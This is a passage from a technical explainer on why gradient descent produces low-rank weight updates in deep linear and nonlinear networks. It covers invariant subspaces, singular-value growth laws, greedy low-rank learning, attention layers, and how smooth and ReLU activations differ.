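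The difference affects the accumulated update, W(t) − W(0). Within the invariant subspace, this update is a fixed rotation times ρ(t) − ε, so it has d − 2r singular values equal to ε − ρ(t). In the three-layer network, they would be about 0.0001 for the small start and 0.6 for the large one. If there were 24 of them, they would add about 8.8 to the sum of the update's squared entries for the large start, as much as a single singular value of about 3. The update may then not look low-rank, even though the theorem holds exactly.

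Yaras and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a three-layer network with d = 30 and a random target of rank 3. This leaves 24 invariant directions and 6 active ones. They trained the network without weight decay and tracked the first layer's singular values and the angle between each singular vector and its starting position. Plots of the other two layers showed the same structure.

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024) later repeat the illustration with ε = 1 in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, and describe the shared singular value as undergoing "minimal changes". At that scale, the description can be right only for a short run or a low learning rate. By the formula, ρ reaches 0.92 when the learning rate times the number of steps is 0.1, and 0.40 when it is 10.

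The later paper also proves bounds on ρ. If ε is at most 1 and η is at most 1/(λ + ε), then

ε(1 − η(λ + ε))ᵗ ≤ ρ(t) ≤ ε(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

The lower bound is loose. For ε = 0.1, no decay and a learning rate of 0.01, it guarantees only that ρ is at least 0.037 after 1,000 steps, while the true value for three layers is 0.0999. The gap arises because the proof replaces ε²ᴸ⁻² with the larger number ε to get a simpler formula. Keeping the original power would give a bound of 0.0999.

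### Weight decay and depth

The upper bound implies that ρ shrinks at least exponentially with any positive weight decay λ, so the weights themselves approach a matrix of rank at most 2r. Without decay, ρ still tends to zero, but extremely slowly when it starts small. For three layers and a learning rate of 0.01, ρ takes about 3.75 million steps to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Weight decay would reduce this to about 700 steps with λ = 0.1, and to about 140,000 with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the setting for VGG-16 in the four-network figure.

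The weights can therefore end up with approximate rank 2r in two ways. Either ε is tiny, so the singular values in the invariant directions are small from the start, or weight decay shrinks them during training. Only a tiny ε also keeps the accumulated update close to rank 2r throughout, because shrinking larger singular values changes the weights in d − 2r directions.

According to Balzano and colleagues, these singular values also decay to zero when depth is large. But in a single weight matrix without weight decay, ρ falls more slowly in a deeper network, as the table shows, because a higher power of ρ is smaller when ρ is below 1. The strength with which the whole network passes an invariant direction, ρᴸ, does shrink with depth. For ε = 0.1, it is about 0.001 with three layers and 0.00001 with five. This contribution is so small that a much smaller network can approximate the original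 closely.

### Networks with only K outputs

A classifier usually has far fewer outputs than its layers have dimensions. The 2023 paper treats this as a separate case. The target Φ and the last weight matrix now have K rows each, the other matrices are still d × d, and d is greater than 2K. In every layer except the last, 2K directions learn and at least d − 2K are invariant. Their shared singular value is exactly

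ρ(t) = ε(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

Without weight decay, it never moves, whatever the value of ε.

The error term disappears because the proof uses input directions v for which the correct output and the untrained network's output are both zero. The network has K outputs, so each requirement imposes at most K equations on v, and the directions that satisfy both form a space of at least d − 2K dimensions. Since the network makes no error on these directions, each gradient step leaves them unchanged, and the error on them is still zero afterward.

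The last matrix is an exception because it has only K singular values, too few to hold d − 2K invariant directions.

The claim of a low-rank update is most literally true in this setting. Without decay, the accumulated update of each earlier layer has rank at most 2K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and layers 784 wide, the rank is at most 20 however long training continues, and at least 764 singular values never change.

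### What happens when the assumptions fail?

The theorem guarantees nothing once r reaches d/2. In classification, the small number of outputs limits the rank, but in a regression problem with d outputs, noise in the data would usually give Φ full rank. A similar problem arises in matrix completion, which aims to recover a low-rank matrix from a sample of its entries, because setting the hidden entries to zero usually destroys the low rank. The 2023 paper explains that the theorem therefore doesn't carry over directly to matrix completion, though the subspaces still drifted much more slowly than the weights inside them.

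The argument assumes **whitened inputs**. Without whitening, the matrix W_L⋯W₁ − Φ in the gradient becomes W_L⋯W₁C − Φ, where C = XXᵀ and Φ = YXᵀ. Multiplying v by C generally mixes v with other directions, including active ones, so the two subspaces no longer stay separate.

Yaras and colleagues tested this with 300 random inputs in 30 dimensions and three outputs. Most singular values stayed at their starting values, and the corresponding subspaces moved very little. But this was a mild test, because they drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution. With that many samples, the largest eigenvalue of C should be only about four times the smallest, according to random matrix theory. For photographs, the ratio is often in the thousands or more because neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. Yaras and colleagues expected the result to hold approximately only for well-conditioned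 inputs, meaning inputs for which this ratio is modest.

Training on small batches also violates the assumption, even if the full dataset is white. A batch of 128 images with 784 pixels each gives a matrix C of rank at most 128, which can't be the identity. Kwon and colleagues used batches of this size to train their deep linear network on MNIST, so the theorem's exact conditions don't hold for its low-rank update.

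Yaras, Wang and colleagues emphasize in *Invariant Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Matrix Factorizations* that the rotations in the starting weights can be arbitrary. This is an advance on some earlier exact solutions, which required starting weights that already lined up with the target. The scale can also differ between layers. If layer l starts at scale ε_l, it has its own shared singular value ρ_l, and the term ρ²ᴸ⁻² in the rule becomes the product of the squared ρ's of all the other layers.

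The assumption that the starting weights are orthogonal is harder to drop. Yaras and colleagues made it to simplify the analysis, and they believe the results could hold for any small starting weights. Balzano and colleagues argue that wide matrices with independent Gaussian entries are approximately orthogonal anyway. This is true of tall matrices, with many more rows than columns, but not of square ones. The singular values of a large square Gaussian matrix range from near zero to about twice their root-mean-square value, however wide the layer is.

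Small weights offer a better reason for optimism, at least in the first layer. Let v be any direction with Φv = 0, and let P be the product of the layers above. Whatever the starting weights, one step without decay gives

W₁(t+1)v = (I − ηPᵀP)W₁(t)v

Unless the learning rate is too high, this multiplication can't make the vector longer. So W₁(t)v is never longer than W₁(0)v, and their difference is at most twice as long as W₁(0)v. Such directions v span d − r dimensions. Therefore, at most r singular values of the first layer's accumulated update can exceed twice the largest singular value of its starting weights. If the starting weights are small and random, the update's other singular values stay small. A symmetric argument applies to the last layer but not to the layers in between, and neither argument proves that the singular directions stay fixed.

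Weight decay also helps. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes deep linear networks that start from ordinary random weights and learn to reconstruct signals lying in a low-dimensional subspace. Under gradient descent with weight decay, the part of the weights that acts outside that subspace shrinks to a low level, and wider networks reach a lower level. The number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with width, but it is very sensitive to the required reconstruction accuracy. The paper shows that little weight remains in the irrelevant directions, which is a weaker result than showing that those directions stay fixed.

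With squared error, the gradient depends linearly on the network's output, so a direction with no error can't develop one later. Cross-entropy first passes the output through a nonlinear function, so changes in the active directions can create errors in other directions.

The invariant directions stay exactly fixed under momentum too. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous change in the weights, and that change also maps an invariant direction v to a multiple of u. Only the rule for ρ becomes more complicated. The 2023 paper shows the same pattern in a run with momentum but leaves the proof to future work.

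The same paper suggests that the result would extend to Adam. It seems unlikely to hold exactly, because Adam can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step. Xu and colleagues' MLP experiments, which also used cross-entropy and unwhitened synthetic data, give some support for an approximate version. With Adam and Muon, most of the weight change still fell within the predicted subspaces, though the share was lower than with momentum.

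## Which singular values grow, in what order and how fast?

The invariant-subspace theorem gives no guarantee when the target matrix has full rank, and real targets are rarely exactly low-rank. If training still raises only a few singular values, this must be because those few grow much faster than the rest, and training stops before the slow ones have grown noticeably.

### A growth law for two layers

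Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a formula for this growth in a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and squared-error loss. Take one singular direction of the target, with singular value s\*. Suppose the first weight matrix sends its input direction to some hidden direction with strength a, and the second matrix sends that hidden direction to the correct output direction with strength b. The network as a whole then has strength s = ab in this direction, and its error is ½(s\* − ab)². For a small learning rate, gradient descent follows

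da/dt = b(s\* − ab) and db/dt = a(s\* − ab)

where the time t is the learning rate times the number of steps. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product obeys

ds/dt = 2s(s\* − s)

The factor s appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's strength. A component that starts near zero therefore grows slowly at first. Its growth is exponential at a rate of 2s\*, and it levels off as s approaches s\*. Starting from s₀, the solution is

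s(t) = s\* / (1 + (s\*/s₀ − 1)e^(−2s\*t))

and s reaches half its target at time ln(s\*/s₀ − 1)/(2s\*). The table gives the results for three components that all start at 0.0001.

| Target s\* | Time to reach half | Whole network at time 10 | Each layer at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 34.5 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, time 10 corresponds to 1,000 steps. A network stopped then looks as if it had learned a rank-two target, because the third component is still below 1% of its final size. By time 100, all three components have reached their targets. The gap between components is narrower in the individual weight matrices, because their singular values are √s.

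The formula assumes that the starting weights already line up with the target's singular directions, which is not the case with ordinary initialization. Saxe and colleagues therefore also simulated networks that started with small random weights, using 32 orthogonal inputs and 1,000 output features. The linear network followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay, and so did a network with a tanh activation. They cautioned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

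Small random weights can work because training aligns them. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) compares the early phase of training to power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. While the weights are near zero, the network's output barely affects the gradient, so each step multiplies the weights by nearly the same matrix. The part of the weights along that matrix's leading eigenvector grows fastest and soon becomes much larger than the rest. Kwon and colleagues saw a similar effect in a deep linear network with orthogonal initialization, where the first and last weight matrices turned toward the target's leading singular vectors.

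### How depth and small weights widen the gaps

Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived a law for any number of layers L and a broad class of losses. Each singular value s of the product W_L⋯W₁ changes at the rate

ds/dt = L s^(2 − 2/L) × g

where g measures how steeply the loss falls as that singular value increases. With whitened inputs, squared error and aligned directions, g = s\* − s, so setting L = 2 gives back the two-layer law. With L = 1 the power is zero, and a component's current size no longer affects how strongly it responds to the gradient. With s\* = 0, the law describes the slow shrinkage of ρ in the invariant directions.

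The law holds for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, when the initial weights are "balanced", meaning that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for each pair of neighboring layers. Scaled orthogonal initialization satisfies this exactly, and weights very close to zero satisfy it approximately. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect balance in standard networks with practical initializations.

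The next table shows the effect of depth for a target with singular values 1 and 0.8. It gives the size of the 0.8 component when the other component reaches half its target.

| Starting value of both | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |

A one-layer model learns both components at the same relative speed, however small their starting value s₀. A two-layer model learns the smaller component later, but the two separate clearly only when s₀ is extremely small. Making s₀ 10,000 times smaller reduces the smaller component only about fivefold at the time the larger one has been learned. In a three-layer model, the smaller component can grow to at most about 125 times s₀ by that time, so its size then is almost proportional to s₀.

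Li and colleagues prove a more general version of this advantage for networks of three or more layers that start from a small multiple of the identity matrix. They also find that adding layers beyond three brings little further improvement. Experiments by Arora and colleagues fit this pattern. When they cut the already small starting weights to a half and a quarter of their size, two-layer networks found solutions closer to low rank, but networks with three or four layers showed no visible change.

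The wider gaps come with a longer wait. A component with target 1 that starts at 0.0001 reaches half its target at time 4.6 with two layers and 20.7 with three. If it starts at 0.00000001, the times are 9.2 and 463. A deep network with very small initial weights may therefore learn nothing in a training run of ordinary length.

### One component at a time

The smaller the starting weights, the closer the smooth growth curves come to steps. In *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) start each layer of a two-layer network at e^(−δ) and measure time in units of δ. In the limit of large δ, a component whose inputs and outputs have correlation σ stays at zero until time 1/σ and then jumps to its final value. Between the k-th jump and the next, the network computes the best rank-k fit to the data. Gidel and colleagues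 prove this for both gradient flow and gradient descent with small finite steps.

Their result also holds for inputs that aren't whitened, as long as the input correlations share the target's singular directions, at least approximately. The order in which components are learned can then differ from the order of their final sizes. If the inputs have variance λ along a direction, the component jumps at time 1/σ, but its final size is σ/λ. For example, a component with σ = 1 and λ = 1 jumps at time 1 and ends at 1, while one with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 jumps at time 10 and ends at 10. A linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, learns its components one by one even though they all end at 1, so its weights look low-rank halfway through training but not at the end.

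A network can learn its components in the same order despite the random noise of small batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a four-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent learned its components in order of size.

All these formulas treat the components as independent. In matrix completion they interact, because the loss covers only some of the entries. Li and colleagues studied this harder case for symmetric matrices of the form UUᵀ and showed that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start imitates a simple procedure, which they call greedy low-rank learning:

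1. Start from the zero matrix and find the single direction in which the loss falls most steeply.
2. Add a tiny component in that direction and train at rank one until progress stops.
3. If the result is not yet optimal, add the steepest remaining direction, train everything again at rank two, and continue in the same way.

Each round also retrains the earlier components, so their directions can change when a new one is added. The proof requires a unique steepest direction in each round and further technical conditions for the later rounds. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible. Gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

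Kwon and colleagues plotted the singular values of a deep linear network's product matrix as the network learned to complete a rank-10 matrix. The network fitted the ten values one after another, while the rest stayed near zero. They saw the same order in three-layer networks with 100 × 100 targets of rank 5 and rank 10, including runs with only 20% of the entries visible. Because the targets had exactly these ranks, the plots are evidence about the order of learning but not about why a network would ignore small components. Their theorem on compressed networks also assumes this order.

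### Does gradient descent minimize the nuclear norm or the rank?

In matrix completion, many matrices fit the visible entries perfectly, yet gradient descent from small weights tends to find one of low rank. To explain this, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that with small enough steps and starting weights, training a product of two matrices leads to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Minimizing this norm is a standard way to look for low-rank matrices. They proved the conjecture for a special case in which the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

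Arora and colleagues found that the same proof works at any depth. In their experiments, however, deeper networks recovered low-rank matrices better, which should not happen if every depth minimizes the same norm. They then compared the networks with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many visible entries, all the methods recovered the true matrix, so these results couldn't show whether the networks were minimizing the nuclear norm. With few visible entries, the networks found matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. The difference was larger for three layers than for two.

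Experiments with finite starting weights can't refute a conjecture about infinitely small ones, but Li and colleagues did so with a proof. Their counterexample is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with six visible entries:

```
   visible entries        smallest nuclear norm      gradient flow's solution

  ?    ?    1   100       100   1    1   100           1    100    1    100
  ?    ?   100   ?         1   100  100   1           100  10000  100  10000
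  1   100   ?    ?         1   100  100   1            1    100    1    100
 100   ?    ?    ?        100   1    1   100          100  10000  100  10000
```

The middle matrix has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, while the one on the right has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start converges to the rank-one matrix. It begins with a single component, and no second one grows because the first can fit all the visible entries. Li and colleagues also cite Razin and Cohen (2020), who described matrix-completion problems in which the rank falls during training while every norm grows without limit.

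Razin and Cohen conjectured that gradient descent implicitly minimizes rank. This is closer to the evidence but must have exceptions. Suppose only the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are visible, and both are 1. If training starts from a small multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries never receive a gradient, so the result is the identity matrix, which has rank two. A matrix of four ones fits just as well and has the same nuclear norm, 2, but its rank is one. The greedy theorem doesn't apply to this example because two directions tie for the steepest. Arora and colleagues use a similar case to rule out a family of measures that approximate rank.

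The greedy procedure is therefore a better description than either quantity. It adds a component only when the existing ones can't fit the data. This usually keeps the rank low, but the procedure never searches for the lowest possible rank.

### Large weights and other optimizers

A network learns its singular values in a less distinct order when its starting weights are large. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a network that starts away from zero learns faster and learns all its singular values at once. Researchers call this "lazy" training, because the weights need to move only slightly to fit the data.

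Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, calculated what this does to the weights. Their first layer starts as an orthogonal matrix with all singular values equal to √(2γ), and their second layer starts at zero. The trained network computes the same function whatever the value of γ, but its first layer looks very different. Take a network with one output and a solution of length 1:

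- With γ = 0.0001, one singular value of the first layer rises from 0.014 to 1.00, and the others end at 0.014.
- With γ = 10, one singular value rises from 4.472 to 4.478, and the others end at 4.472.

Exactly one singular value changes with both the small and the large initialization, and if the inputs are whitened, the accumulated update has rank one in both cases. Only the small initialization leaves the weights themselves close to low-rank. With a large initialization, the update can therefore be low-rank even though the weights are not.

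With several outputs, a large start also makes all components grow on the same schedule. If γ is much larger than the target's singular values and the inputs are whitened, each component has completed a fraction of about 1 − e^(−2γt) of its growth at time t. For a target with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, the network's singular values are then in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1 from the beginning, so stopping early no longer makes the network look simpler than its target.

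Training can start in a lazy phase and later leave it. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyzes a simpler model in which each weight is a product of trainable numbers, and having few nonzero weights is the counterpart of low rank. When the initialization is large and the model has more weights than the data can determine, it first fits the data with many nonzero weights and generalizes badly. Much later, it moves to a solution with few nonzero weights that generalizes well.

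The optimizer can reverse the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzes spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of Muon that sets all the nonzero singular values of each gradient to 1. Every component grows at the same speed until it reaches its target, so the smallest finishes first. In a two-layer network that starts near zero, each layer's strength grows at rate 1, and components with targets 0.1, 1 and 10 finish at about times 0.32, 1 and 3.2. Growth rates therefore can't explain why Muon would produce a low-rank update from a full-rank target. This is consistent with the Muon experiments of Xu and colleagues, which measured which directions changed but didn't measure their order.

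### Gradual rank increase in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea of sequential learning to attention layers. An attention head's four weight matrices act in pairs. The product W_KW_Qᵀ determines how strongly each token attends to every other token, and W_VW_Oᵀ determines what content passes between them.

The theorem assumes that all four matrices are diagonal, so each product has diagonal entries of the form uᵢvᵢ. Each entry behaves like the product ab in the two-layer network. While all the weights are near zero, uᵢ + vᵢ grows roughly as e^(gᵢt), where gᵢ depends on the data and barely changes during this phase. The entry with the largest |gᵢ| becomes noticeable first. The network then settles near a new stationary point, and the process repeats with new values of gᵢ. If the starting weights have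 size α, each stage takes time proportional to log(1/α) and raises the rank of at most one of these products by at most one.

This result allows the rest of the model to be nonlinear, unlike the results for linear networks. But it requires a smooth activation, gradient flow and very small starting weights, and it applies only when the attention weights alone are trained. It also assumes that each stage ends at a strict local minimum, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked only in a toy model. Cross-entropy loss can violate this assumption because it can keep the weights growing forever.

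Boix-Adserà and colleagues dropped most of these restrictions in their experiments. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They trained all the layers with Adam and cross-entropy, and measured the change in each head's two products from their starting values. The stable rank of this change rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial products. It grew more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which made the gradual rise easier to see. This suggests that the rank of the update depends partly on the task, as expected from the growth laws.

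The measurements probably make the updates look lower in rank than they are, because both the stable rank and the multiplication of two matrices reduce the influence of small singular values. A low-rank change in W_KW_Qᵀ therefore doesn't show that W_K and W_Q each changed in equally few directions.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also varied the starting scale in a six-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, multiplying the initial weights of nearly all the layers by a common factor and comparing the results across attention heads. As in linear networks, smaller starting weights gave weight changes of lower stable rank and a clearer sequence, but the change was still low-rank at the default scale.

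## What happens when the network has nonlinear activations?

In a deep linear network, most singular directions can stay exactly fixed while the weights learn. With a nonlinear activation, they no longer stay exactly fixed, because the activation's slope varies across hidden units and training examples, and those slopes enter the gradient. Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result for two-layer networks with smooth activations, which bounds how much a step can change the weights outside a small block. The bound depends on how close the gradient is to rank K and how far its leading directions have turned since training began.

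### What the slopes do to the gradient

Take a network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and an activation f between them. Let X hold the N training inputs as columns and Y the desired outputs, and let E = W₂f(W₁X) − Y be the errors. Under squared-error loss, the gradient for the first layer is

G₁ = [(W₂ᵀE) ∘ f′(W₁X)] Xᵀ

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry and f′ is the slope of the activation. Without an activation, every slope is 1, and G₁ has rank at most K, as before. Unequal slopes can raise the rank, as in this example:

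```
1  1  1       1  0  0       1  0  0
1  1  1   ∘   1  1  0   =   1  1  0
1  1  1       1  1  1       1  1  1
```

The matrix of ones has rank one, but the product has rank three.

The linear proof also relies on the network responding to each input direction independently of the others. With a nonlinear activation, the slope at a hidden unit depends on the whole input, so changes in the active directions can alter the network's response to the other directions.

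Small weights reduce both problems if the activation is smooth. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short interval, so hidden units with inputs near zero all have nearly the same slope. GELU, a common activation in transformers, has a slope of 0.5 at zero, and its slope stays within 0.008 of that value for inputs between −0.01 and 0.01. The gradient is then close to 0.5 × W₂ᵀEXᵀ, which has rank at most K.

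### The two-layer theorem

The theorem of Xu and colleagues makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, and K is less than half the input dimension d.
- The hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.
- W₁ starts as a scaled (semi-)orthogonal matrix with a small scale ε.
- W₂ has full row rank and stays frozen, so only W₁ learns.
- The activation has f(0) = 0 and bounded first and second derivatives.
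- Training uses squared error and full-batch gradient descent, with a small learning rate, and the errors stay bounded.

Then two rotations U and V exist such that, at every step,

```
              [ M(t)   B(t) ]
W₁(t)  =  U   [             ]  Vᵀ
              [ C(t)   D(t) ]
```

M is the active block. It has 2K columns and, if W₁ is square, 2K rows. At the start, B and C are zero and D is ε times the identity, just as in the linear theorem. In the linear case, B and C stay zero and D stays a multiple of the identity. Here all three can change, but for each of them the Frobenius norm of the change in one step satisfies

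‖change‖ / √p ≤ η √(σ₁²A²/p + σ²ₖ₊₁), with k = K and p = d − 2K

where σ₁ and σₖ₊₁ are singular values of the current gradient. A measures how far the gradient's K leading directions have turned since the first step. It is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the K angles between the old and new subspaces, calculated for both the input and the output directions, and the larger result counts.

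The bound comes from considering an input direction v outside the active ones, where one step changes W₁v by −ηG₁v. Xu and colleagues choose v at right angles to the K leading input directions of the first gradient, so at first only the remaining singular values, each at most σₖ₊₁, can contribute to this change. If the leading directions later turn toward v, they also contribute, by at most σ₁ times the sine of the angle they have turned. The same argument applies to the output side and, as in the linear proof, adds another K conditions. The rotations depend only on the starting weights and the first gradient, so one forward and backward pass can find them.

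If we remove the activation, both terms are zero. The gradient then has rank K, and with a frozen second layer its leading directions stay fixed, so the bound correctly gives no change outside the active block.

The bound loosens as the gradient's leading directions turn. Suppose the gradient has K equal singular values and no others. If all its leading directions have turned by 10°, at most 3% of the step's squared size can fall in any one of the other blocks. The limit rises to 50% at 45° and 100% at 90°, where the theorem no longer restricts the step. The theorem also limits each step separately, so small changes outside the active block could still add up over thousands of steps.

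### What keeps the gradient stable?

A corollary estimates how the bound changes over time. For the first step, the bound is proportional to ε. After that, it is roughly of the form q(1 − q), where q falls from 1 to 0 during training. The bound is small at first because the gradient's direction has barely changed, and small again at the end because the gradient itself is small.

Xu and colleagues proved the estimate for the first step. The estimate for later steps rests on three patterns that they observed in runs of 250 steps but did not prove:

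- The gradient shrinks geometrically.
- Its K leading singular values shrink at a similar rate.
- Its (K+1)th singular value stays well below the Kth singular value of W₂ᵀYXᵀ, which sets the scale of the first gradient.

They acknowledge that this assumption is quite strict in broader settings. The corollary's formula for later steps also seems to lack a term, because the last line of its proof contains the gradient's (K+1)th singular value and the formula doesn't. Adding a term proportional to ε would probably fix this, since that singular value starts at about ε and can't grow faster than the gradient changes.

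Even if the three patterns hold, the corollary doesn't show that the total change outside the active block is small. Summing the q(1 − q) bound over all steps gives a fixed amount that doesn't shrink as ε or the learning rate decreases. The evidence that the total change is small in practice comes from experiments.

Xu and colleagues trained two-layer networks under the theorem's conditions, with 1,000 inputs of dimension 64, four classes, 72 hidden units and ε = 0.01. They used the smooth activations GELU, ELU and SiLU. With each one, the active block accounted for almost all of the squared change in W₁, although it contains only 128 of the matrix's 4,608 entries. Training the second layer as well made almost no difference, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the theorem's assumption that this layer is frozen.

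This experiment probably tested the effect of nonlinearity only weakly. The second layer had random entries between −1 and 1, so 72 hidden outputs of only about 0.02 each can combine to give an output of 1. GELU produces outputs of that size from inputs of about 0.05, and for inputs that small its slope stays between 0.46 and 0.54. By this rough estimate, the networks remained close to linear even after they learned the task.

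### Why a kink matters

Most "nonsmooth" activations have a single kink. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. Leaky ReLU keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs, and randomized ReLU draws that slope at random.

Xu and colleagues compared these three with ELU, GELU and SiLU in four-layer MLPs. The data were 2,000 points in 32 dimensions, drawn from four Gaussian clusters and then whitened. The researchers initialized every layer as a scaled orthogonal matrix and trained with full-batch gradient descent. If the linear theorem held here, with d = 32 and K = 4, training would not change the 24 singular directions between the top four and the bottom four.

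With the smooth activations, the middle 24 directions turned much more slowly, and their singular values stayed closer to their initial values. This difference appeared in each of the first three layers, though the middle directions still moved in all six networks.

The smooth networks in this comparison began almost linear despite their large initial weights (ε = 1), because whitening made the inputs tiny. With 2,000 examples and XXᵀ = I, a typical first-layer hidden unit receives an input of about 0.02 at the start, where GELU's slope is within about 0.02 of 0.5.

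No such scaling helps ReLU. Its slope depends only on the sign of the input, and dividing all the weights by a thousand changes no signs. With random weights, about half the slopes are 0 and half are 1, so we can write the table of slopes as

½ + ½ × (a table of random signs)

The first part gives half of the linear network's gradient, with rank at most K. The second randomly flips the signs of the entries of W₂ᵀE, which scatters the matrix over many directions without changing its squared size. Multiplying by Xᵀ can remove some of the scattered part, but generally not all. The Leaky-ReLU in the experiment had a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, so the two coefficients become 0.505 and 0.495. This explains why it behaved much like ReLU.

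A single step can therefore change directions that a smooth network would leave mostly unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights and exactly as many examples as input dimensions. If the hidden layer is wide enough, all but the last K singular values of the first gradient stay above a level that doesn't shrink with ε. They also tested a more ordinary case, with 1,000 examples in 64 dimensions and ε set to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For GELU, the 60 smaller singular values of the gradient grew in proportion to ε. For ReLU, they didn't depend on ε and were of a similar order of magnitude to the top four.

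The argument concerns the first step, so it doesn't show that a ReLU network ends training with high-rank weights. The scattered part may point in different directions at later steps and partly cancel, while the leading part keeps adding up. Xu and colleagues also cite proofs that the first-layer weights of two-layer ReLU and Leaky-ReLU networks converge to a bounded stable rank. Those weights could still be disturbed in many directions, because small singular values contribute little to stable rank.

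### Gradients of rank one and rank two

A gradient can also be close to low-rank when the weights are not small. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies the first training step of a two-layer network with one output, a smooth activation, a fixed second layer and ordinary Gaussian starting weights. The data are also Gaussian, and the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow in proportion. The hidden units' inputs are then of ordinary size, and the activation's slope varies considerably across them.

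The gradient is still close to a multiple of Xᵀyaᵀ, an outer product built from the inputs X (with one example per row), the labels y and the second-layer weights a. This component comes from the activation's average slope. The rest of the gradient comes from variation around that average and has no consistent direction, so its largest singular value is smaller than the full gradient's by a factor of about √n, ignoring logarithms.

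"Close" here means that the largest singular value of the error is small. Many small singular values could still matter together, as in the plots of accumulated updates. The theorem allows an error with n singular values, each 1/√n times the leading singular value, and their squares would add up to the square of the leading one.

Ba and colleagues also showed that, in the limit, this step leaves all but the largest singular value of the weights where they were. The largest one moves only if the strength θ of the rank-one step is large enough. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, the singular values of the starting weights fill the range from 0 to 2. A step with θ = 2 pushes one singular value out to 2.5, but if θ is 1 or less, none leaves the range. So someone who plots only the singular values of W(t) can miss a nearly rank-one update.

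In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) extended the analysis from one training step to two. If the learning rates for the two steps grow with the width N as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the second step can add α₂/(½ − α₁) directions, rounded down. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.45, it can add four directions, even though the network has only one output. With large learning rates, a nonlinear network can therefore exceed the linear theorem's 2K directions after only two steps. The theorem of Xu and colleagues excludes this case because it requires a small learning rate.

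The data matter as well. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, allowed one input direction to vary much more than the others, as often happens in real data. Its standard deviation is n^ν, where a larger ν means a more dominant direction. The gradient of a one-output network then has two main components. One depends on the network's errors and the ordinary variation in the inputs, and the other points along the dominant input direction. For smooth activations, under further conditions, the gradient is close to:

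- rank one if ν is below ¼, with the error component in front
- rank two if ν is between ¼ and ½

When ν is above ½, the gradient is again close to rank one, but it follows the dominant input direction. This also holds for ReLU. Sonthalia and colleagues estimated ν at about 0.78 for MNIST and 0.36 for CIFAR-10 images after a pretrained network had turned them into features.

Their experiments are also relevant to the quantity A in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. The gradient's leading direction stayed stable throughout training when the network's output was divided by the width, but changed substantially when the output was divided by the square root of the width. With a moderately dominant input direction, the gradient switched partway through training from the error component to the dominant input direction, while the loss kept falling smoothly. After a switch like that, A would be near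 its maximum and the bound would give almost no information. The stability that Xu and colleagues observed therefore depends on their setup, and a different scaling or dataset can remove it.

### Why did VGG show low-rank updates?

VGG-16 normally uses ReLU, yet the four-network figure showed a low-rank accumulated update for it. This looks like a conflict with the activation comparison.

The choice of layer probably isn't the explanation. The VGG plot shows the penultimate matrix, while the plots in Xu and colleagues' main text show the first layer. But Xu and colleagues also plotted the penultimate (third) matrix of their four-layer networks, and the difference between smooth and nonsmooth activations was just as visible there.

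The two groups plotted different quantities, and this matters more. The VGG plot shows the singular values of W(t) − W(0), while Xu and colleagues measured how far singular directions of W(t) turned. Suppose a 2 × 2 part of a weight matrix changes like this:

```
at the start        after some training

  1    0              1.1    0.05
  0    1              0.05   1
```

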